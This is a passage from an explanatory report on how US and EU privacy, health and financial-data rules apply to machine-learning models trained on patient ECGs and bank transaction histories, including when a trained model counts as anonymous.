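The FTC first enforced the rule in February 2023, against GoodRx, which offers medicine discounts and online medical appointments. According to the FTC, GoodRx had promised not to share users' health information with advertisers but sent it to Facebook, Google and others. In August 2019, it listed users who had bought particular medicines, including some for heart disease and blood pressure, and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook to show them health advertisements.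 GoodRx also displayed a seal on its telehealth page that falsely suggested it complied with HIPAA.

GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $1.5 million. More than 55 million people had used its services since 2017, so the penalty came to about three cents per user. The other terms probably matter more. GoodRx may not share health data for advertising, must get users' consent before sharing it for most other purposes, and had to tell the companies that received the data to delete it.

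That order didn't mention models trained on the data, but the FTC can order companies to destroy such models. In 2022 it required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy any algorithms built from data its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent. The FTC brought that case under a children's privacy law, but a watch maker that trains an encoder on recordings it had no right to use risks losing the encoder as well as paying a fine.

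Some states add their own rules. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires consent for collecting health data beyond what a service needs, and lets residents sue.

### Health data under the GDPR

The GDPR covers any information about a person who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Health data belong to a special category that organisations may not use unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads this category broadly, and held in 2024 that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even when the medicines need no prescription. A watch's heart recordings are clearly health data. If a company uses them to identify the wearer, they also count as biometric data, another special category.

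To train an encoder on health data, a European hospital needs both a legal ground for using personal data and an exception that permits the use of health data. The exception for treatment doesn't obviously cover building a model for other organisations. The most likely exceptions are each patient's explicit consent and scientific research. The research exception depends on EU or national law, so it differs between countries. A smartwatch maker will usually need explicit consent. Both organisations must also complete a written risk assessment before using health data on a large scale.

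Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that pseudonymised data generally remain personal data under the GDPR. An ECG file that has passed HIPAA's de-identification checklist can therefore still be health data in Europe, especially if the hospital keeps a code that links it to the patient.

Whether health data is personal can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that coded data may be personal for the organisation that has the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Under that ruling, the same ECG files from the hospital might be anonymous data for the university but personal data for the monitor maker. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write a similar test into the GDPR, so an assessor should check the current text before relying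 on this distinction.

### Reuse in secure environments

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will give researchers and companies a common way to reuse health data. Most of its rules on reuse apply only from March 2029, so in December 2026 nobody can yet rely on them. They will work like this:

1. Hospitals and other holders describe their data in a public catalogue. The regulation also covers data from medical devices and wellness apps.
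2. A university or company asks a national health data access body for a permit and states its purpose. Training and testing algorithms can qualify.
3. The access body supplies anonymised data or, if the purpose requires it, pseudonymised data.
4. The applicant works on the data inside a secure processing environment and may take out only non-personal results.

The regulation forbids users from re-identifying anyone, and from using the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance or credit. Patients can opt out, with limited exceptions.

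The fourth step is the hard one for anyone training a model. A table of averages is easy to take out of the environment, but an encoder can be taken out only if it is non-personal, and deciding that requires judging whether parameters can contain personal data.

### When a trained model is anonymous

European regulators disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data. In July 2024 the data-protection authority in Hamburg argued that large language models store none, because their parameters hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

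To count as anonymous, a model must pass two tests, allowing for every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

- the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model itself must be insignificant;
- so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether or not the person asking intends to.

Under the Board's standard, extraction includes probabilistic extraction, so an attacker doesn't have to be certain. The likelihood of extraction must also be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average risk isn't enough. Meeting the standard therefore requires testing the risk patient by patient, as Knolle and colleagues did.

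The developer has to prove the claim. The Board lists evidence that regulators may consider, including how the developer selected and reduced the data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted membership inference, reconstruction and similar attacks. It sets no threshold for any of these, such as a maximum AUC or epsilon. It also considers the setting, because the public can attack a published model in ways that a few employees using an internal one probably won't.

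The GDPR no longer applies to an anonymous model, even if the developer broke the law in training it, though regulators can still punish the developer for that. If a model isn't anonymous, everyone who holds its parameters holds personal data and needs a legal ground for doing so. The opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts, and it doesn't cover the extra conditions for health data.

### Where technical and legal tests disagree

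Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that HIPAA and the GDPR sort information into categories, while the danger from a model varies by degree. They rate each leak by what the attacker must already know and by what the model then reveals, and apply the scheme to six invented scenarios. Four of them show how the technical and legal answers can come apart:

| Scenario | Technical result | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
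| A note-writing tool puts another patient's name and phone number in a chart | Clear leak | Disclosure of patient information | Disclosure of health data |
| A generic request produces a near copy of someone's brain scan | Clear leak | Uncertain, since the training scans had been de-identified | Personal data if someone could reasonably link the scan to the patient |
| A model reveals that a known patient's tissue sample was in a breast-cancer training set | Successful membership test | Uncertain, since the model reproduces no identifier | Probably health data |
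| A hospital reuses research records to build a commercial model | No leak to find | No limit if the records were properly de-identified | Possibly unlawful, even with no leak |

The answers all agree only in the first row. In the third, a tester would report a serious result, but HIPAA's checklist has no entry for membership of a training set. The researchers think that evidence of leakage could undermine a hospital's claim to have no actual knowledge, though they call the law here uncertain. In the fourth row, the hospital could be in breach even if every attack failed, because patients who agreed to medical research may not have agreed to a commercial product, and membership tests cannot detect a missing legal ground.

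The EU's AI Act doesn't settle these cases. From August 2027 at the earliest, it will require risk management for clinical AI that counts as a regulated medical device needing outside assessment. The researchers note that the Act sets no threshold for memorisation, reconstruction or membership inference.

The researchers' scheme also requires judgement. In a fifth scenario, someone asks for an example note about a woman in her thirties seen at a named hospital in March 2024 with particular findings. The researchers class this as needing no information about a specific patient, but those details could easily describe one woman, and the scenario includes clues that she had posted online. Two careful assessors could place the same leak at opposite ends of the scale. The scheme is still useful because assessors must write down what the attacker needs, which neither law's categories require.

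### Applying the rules to the hospital's encoder

If the hospital is American, it should ask an expert to assess both the encoder and the ECGs, and to consider each partner separately. Safe Harbor is a poor fit because the hospital's own matching tests may have given it actual knowledge that the data could identify patients. The expert might well find the risk very small for the university. That finding would be hard to defend for the monitor maker, which may hold named recordings, as long as the encoder contains what it learned from the inherited heart disease clinic's 150 patients.

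If the expert can't approve the encoder, the hospital should treat the file as patient information. It would then need patients' authorisation or another permission under HIPAA to share it. An ethics or privacy board can waive individual authorisation for research, which might help the university. The monitor maker's product development probably wouldn't qualify for a waiver, and HIPAA forbids selling patient information without authorisation, with few exceptions.

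The hospital can keep the model's parameters and run the model as a service instead of handing over the file, but this creates new duties. If the university's clinic sends the hospital its patients' ECGs to be turned into embeddings, the hospital becomes the clinic's business associate and needs an agreement with it. If the monitor maker sends wearers' recordings without their authorisation, the maker may have to report a breach to the FTC.

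A European hospital would first check its legal grounds for training the encoder. If patients agreed only to research within the hospital, it may need fresh consent before building an encoder for a company, whatever the results of the attack tests. It must then decide whether it can show that the encoder is anonymous. It probably can't if the training data include the clinic's recordings, because even a probabilistic sign that a patient's recordings were used reveals a diagnosis, and the risk must be insignificant for each of the 150 patients. If the encoder isn't anonymous, every partner that downloaded it would hold health data and need its own legal grounds, and a patient's request for erasure could apply to every copy.

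Training the shared encoder without the clinic's recordings would make both cases much easier. The hospital would still have to test the encoder on the other patients, because leaving out the clinic's recordings doesn't make the rest anonymous, and some of those patients may have conditions that their ECGs reveal. The hospital could train a second encoder on the clinic's recordings and let the university use it only on the hospital's own computers, under an agreement that covers both the recordings and the model.

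## Meeting the rules for bank and payment data

Suppose a customer links her bank account to a budgeting service. A data aggregator, a company such as Plaid that connects apps to many banks, collects two years of her payments and passes them to the service. The service sends them to a model provider, whose language model writes a summary of her spending. Four organisations now hold the same transaction history, with different duties:

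| Who holds the history | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Financial privacy rule and bank security guidelines | GDPR, payment-services law and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) |
| Data aggregator | Financial privacy rule and Safeguards Rule | GDPR, payment-services law and DORA |
| Budgeting service | Financial privacy rule and Safeguards Rule | The same as the aggregator if it reads accounts itself, otherwise mainly GDPR |
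| Model provider working for the service | Mainly its contract with the service, and consumer-protection law | GDPR, usually as processor, and its contract |

If she linked the account directly to an AI assistant, the model provider would replace the budgeting service and probably take on its duties. However, US regulators don't seem to have settled when a general AI company counts as a financial company.

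### Privacy notices in the United States

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 applies to "financial institutions", which include banks and companies that process financial data or give financial advice. Its privacy rule requires them to tell customers what they collect and with whom they share it. Before they share identifiable data with an unrelated company, they must usually let the customer opt out. They do not have to offer this choice when they share data to prevent fraud or at the customer's direction, as in the transfer to the budgeting service.

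The rule limits what a bank discloses, not how it uses the data itself, so an American bank can generally train a model on its customers' payments without asking them. But a company that receives data under one of the exceptions may use it only for the purpose that the exception covers. This should stop the budgeting service from selling the history to an advertiser. Whether the service may train a model on the history is less clear, since improving a budgeting tool is arguably part of providing it.

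The rule's definition of protected information includes the fact that someone is a bank's customer, which a successful person-level membership test on the bank's model would reveal. However, the rule does not protect "blind data" without identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers. The card histories in which four purchases singled out 90% of people contained none of these. The financial rule has no equivalent of HIPAA's actual-knowledge condition or expert's opinion, so a bank could remove these identifiers, follow the wording of the rule and still share histories that a retailer could match to its loyalty cards.

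### The Safeguards Rule

The Act also requires companies to keep customer data secure. For aggregators, budgeting services and most other financial companies that are not banks, the details are in the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule:

| Subject | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Access | Let people see only the customer data they need, and log what they do |
| Encryption | Encrypt customer data in storage and when sending them over outside networks |
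| Login | Use multi-factor login for anyone who reaches an information system |
| Testing | Commission a simulated attack every year and scan for weaknesses every six months, or monitor continuously |
| Suppliers | Choose capable suppliers, write security duties into their contracts and reassess them periodically |
| Deletion | Delete data within two years of last using them to serve the customer, unless there is a legitimate need to keep them |
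| Breaches | Tell the Commission within 30 days if someone obtains the unencrypted data of at least 500 people without authorisation |

This is stricter than HIPAA's current Security Rule. A company can replace encryption or multi-factor login with another control only if the person in charge of its security approves. Companies with data on fewer than 5,000 people are exempt from some duties, including the yearly simulated attack.

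The model provider's main duties come through the supplier requirement, under which the budgeting service must check the provider's security and set out the provider's duties in a contract. The contract should say how long the provider keeps prompts and whether it may train on them. Under the deletion rule, if the customer closes her budgeting account in March 2027, the service must normally delete her history by March 2029. An embedding stored under her name is probably customer data as well.

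Banks follow separate guidelines from their own regulators. These list similar measures, but a bank must adopt only those it judges appropriate. Banks must also tell their regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours, as Pape reports in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026). That deadline applies to incidents that disrupt the bank's business or are likely to, so the quiet theft of payment histories might not trigger it. Under older guidance that covers such theft, banks should notify their regulator as soon as possible when someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive customer data, and warn customers if misuse is reasonably possible.

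### Section 1033

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives Americans a right to obtain their financial data electronically, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not issue detailed rules until October 2024. *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) requires banks and other providers to make account data available to customers and to third parties that customers authorise, and sets privacy duties for those third parties.

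These duties would have given the budgeting customer much clearer protection. The aggregator and the service could have collected, used and kept only the data reasonably necessary for the product she had asked for, which would not have covered targeted advertising, cross-selling or selling the data. The service could have used her payment data to improve the budgeting tool, and so probably to train a model for it, but not to build a credit-scoring model for other companies. It would also have had to hold the model provider to the same limits by contract. According to the CFPB, access would have lasted at most a year unless she renewed it, and cancelling would have had to be simple.

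Nobody currently has to comply with the CFPB's 2024 rule, although the largest banks were due to do so by April 2026 and the smallest covered ones by 2030. The Bank Policy Institute, a Kentucky bank and that state's bankers' association sued as soon as the CFPB released the rule, as Kelley Drye's *CFPB Pushes Move to an Open Banking System* describes. Under new leadership in 2025, the Bureau first asked the court to strike down the rule, then decided to rewrite it. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) invited comments on security, privacy, who may act as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge fees. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule until the Bureau finishes reconsidering it.

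In August 2026 the Bureau sent the White House a new proposal for review, but its contents were not yet public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). There appears to be no final replacement. For now, the limits on reusing a customer's payment data come from the older privacy rule, contracts and companies' promises, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce.

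### Who should pay

The 2024 rule banned banks from charging for access. The Bureau was considering letting them charge after a certain number of free requests, according to a June report by the law firm Ballard Spahr, cited in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expect either the banks or the financial-technology companies to sue, depending on how the fees work.

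Banks argue that they pay to build and secure the connections while aggregators profit from them. They also argue that Congress meant a customer's representative to be someone like a trustee or lawyer, not any company whose terms the customer has accepted. JPMorgan didn't wait for the new rule, and by late 2025 it had agreed contracts under which the main aggregators, including Plaid, pay for access.

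Aggregators and the apps that depend on them reply that the data belong to the customer, and that fees would let banks price out their competitors. Their trade body, the Financial Data and Technology Association, told the Bureau that it has long lobbied for a federal rule (FDATA, 2025). The research group FinRegLab (2025) also stressed the "pivotal importance" of customer-directed transfers to innovation and competition. For example, lenders can use the data to assess applicants by their cash flow, which can help people with a short credit record. Consumer groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have generally agreed with the aggregators that access should be free, but they have also supported the 2024 limits on reuse and want tighter limits on what aggregators do with the data.

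A fee could help or harm privacy, depending on its size and design. Suppose a bank charged one cent per request and a budgeting service with a million users refreshed every account four times a day. The service would pay $14.6 million a year, or $3.65 million if it refreshed once a day. Such a fee would discourage companies from collecting data they don't need. But it would also give them a reason to ask for customers' passwords and read the bank's website instead, which banks already object to.

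### Consent and authentication in Europe

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since 2018, requires banks to give registered companies access to a customer's payment accounts when the customer explicitly consents. Banks can't require a contract first, so they can't charge the company for the basic connection. The company may use, access or store the customer's data only for the account information service she explicitly requested. This limit is similar to the one that the CFPB cannot currently enforce.

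The European Data Protection Board treats this consent as part of the customer's contract with the service, so the company still needs a legal ground under the GDPR. A transaction history can also contain health data, because the EU's highest court reads that category broadly. A service that scans payments to clinics for signs of illness would need one of the GDPR's exceptions for health data, and the customer's agreement to link her account would probably not be enough.

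PSD2 also requires strong authentication, with some exceptions, when a customer accesses her account online or makes an electronic payment. She must prove who she is with two different kinds of evidence, such as a password, a registered phone or her fingerprint. When an aggregator reads the account on her behalf, the bank normally asks her to repeat this every 180 days. If she has forgotten about an old budgeting app, it will therefore usually lose access when the next authentication is due.

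In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, provisionally agreed on rules to replace PSD2. Customers would get a dashboard where they could see and cancel each company's access. Banks would also have to refund many customers tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank, a fraud that stolen transaction histories make easier. The new rules will apply only after a transition period, so PSD2 still applies in December 2026.

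A separate proposal, the Financial Data Access regulation, would extend data sharing to mortgages, savings, investments, pensions and some insurance. The Commission published it in 2023. Negotiations have been slow, and there appears to be no final text. The proposal allows banks and insurers to ask for reasonable compensation, so Europe may end up with free access to payment accounts and paid access to most other financial data. It also provides for guidelines on how companies may use customers' data in credit scoring and in pricing life and health insurance.

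### Outside technology suppliers

DORA has applied to EU banks, payment companies and account information services since January 2025. A bank that sends transaction data to a model provider remains responsible for the risk. It must assess the provider before signing, keep a register of all its technology contracts and make sure each contract covers certain points, including:

- where the provider stores and processes the data;
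- how the bank gets its data back if the provider fails or the contract ends;
- what help the provider gives after an incident;
- when the bank can end the contract.

If the service supports a critical or important function, such as live fraud detection, the bank also needs the right to inspect the provider and a tested plan for leaving it. Banks may find this hard to negotiate with a large AI company that offers every customer the same terms.

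Banks must report major incidents to their supervisor within four hours of classifying them as major, and within 24 hours of discovering them. European supervisors also oversee critical suppliers directly, and their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the main cloud providers. Most of these duties concern keeping services running and data secure, so a model provider could meet all of them even if its model revealed whose payment data it was trained on.

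### What bank supervisors expect from validation

US bank regulators have guidance on checking models, which they replaced in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes three parts of validation:

1. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data.
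2. They compare its outputs with what actually happened, such as which payments turned out to be fraudulent.
3. The bank keeps monitoring it, in case customers or markets change.

The reviewers should have enough expertise and independence to challenge the developers, and enough influence to get the model changed. A bank that buys a model should learn about its design, training data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

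The guidance never mentions privacy, and none of this requires a test for privacy leakage. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", mostly from decisions based on a model's output. A model that caught every fraud but revealed the bank's customers could pass all three parts. The closest check to a privacy test is running the model on data it wasn't trained on, which can reveal overfitting. But the clinical models that exposed a few patients almost completely were also accurate on new patients.

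The guidance isn't compulsory. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. They also excluded generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new and fast-changing. It is unclear whether the guidance covers transaction models, because it does not define "generative", and a model that learns by predicting a customer's next payment may also be able to generate an invented payment history.

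The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners. The title is the US government's current term for AI. Privacy is one of the framework's 16 components. The OCC suggests that banks base their controls on the consequences of failure rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

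The framework covers data in more detail than the April guidance does. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that banks may consider the new data that a system creates, including embeddings and logs. The privacy considerations it lists include permitted use, data minimisation, retention, deletion, consent and vendors, but not membership inference or reconstruction. Morrison Foerster also notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards, so banks would not have to test for leakage even if the framework discussed it in detail.

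Banks should still expect questions about AI. PYMNTS reported in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) that regulators have begun asking them in routine examinations. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of US banks had published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

The best legal argument for testing models for leakage comes from the security guidelines under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which require banks to identify reasonably foreseeable threats that could lead to the disclosure or misuse of customer information. After years of published attacks, a bank would struggle to argue that leakage from a model was unforeseeable. European guidance is more direct. In EDPS (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor identifies the disclosure of training data by an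 AI system as a specific risk and pairs it with technical measures. The guidance is written for EU institutions, but a bank could use its list of risks and measures.

### Card numbers

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard is a set of security rules from a council founded by the large card companies. Companies that handle card data follow it because their contracts require it. They must make stored card numbers unreadable, for example with encryption or tokens, and use multi-factor login for systems that hold card data. After a payment goes through, shops and their processors must not keep the security code printed on the card.

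Once the card number is removed, the standard does not protect the shop, date and amount, so a payment history can meet the standard and still single out one person. The main lesson for model developers is to replace card numbers before training. Otherwise, the training system falls under the whole standard, and a generative model that could reproduce a card number might count as an unprotected copy of that number.

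### Applying the rules to the bank's transaction model

If the bank is American, it could probably train the model on its three million customers' payment records without asking them, provided its privacy notice describes its practices accurately. It would have more duties if it offered the model to outside lenders, because they would send it the payment records of people who may have no relationship with the bank. The bank should use those records only to return a score or embedding, and its contracts should say whether it can keep them to train the next version. It should delete them unless the lenders and their customers have clearly allowed it to keep them for training.

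If lenders use a bank's score to decide who gets credit, the bank may count as a credit reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It would then have to take care that its reports are accurate and investigate disputes, which would be very difficult for an embedding. Fraud scores for shops are less likely to cause this problem, as long as nobody reuses them for lending. The bank could therefore start with fraud scores and refuse to supply embeddings to lenders.

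The bank should also validate the credit score separately. The April guidance warns that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk, and a model that recognises stolen cards may be poor at predicting who will repay a loan. Outside lenders that follow the guidance will want to know about the training data and test results. The bank can give them summary figures from its membership and attribute tests.

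While the Bureau reconsiders the 2024 rule's limits, the bank can write them into its contracts for the app that would let customers connect their accounts. Each lender would agree to collect only the data it needs for the loan application, and not to sell the data or use them for advertising. A lender that objects has probably planned another use for the data, and the bank should ask what it is before issuing an access token.

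A European bank would need a legal ground under the GDPR to reuse its customers' payment data in a product it sells to others, and would have particular trouble with payments that reveal illness. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision about a person if the lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR's restrictions on such decisions would then apply to the bank that calculates the score, even though the lender sends the rejection. European banks that bought the scores would probably treat the bank as a technology supplier under DORA, and could demand inspection rights if they used the scores for an important function.
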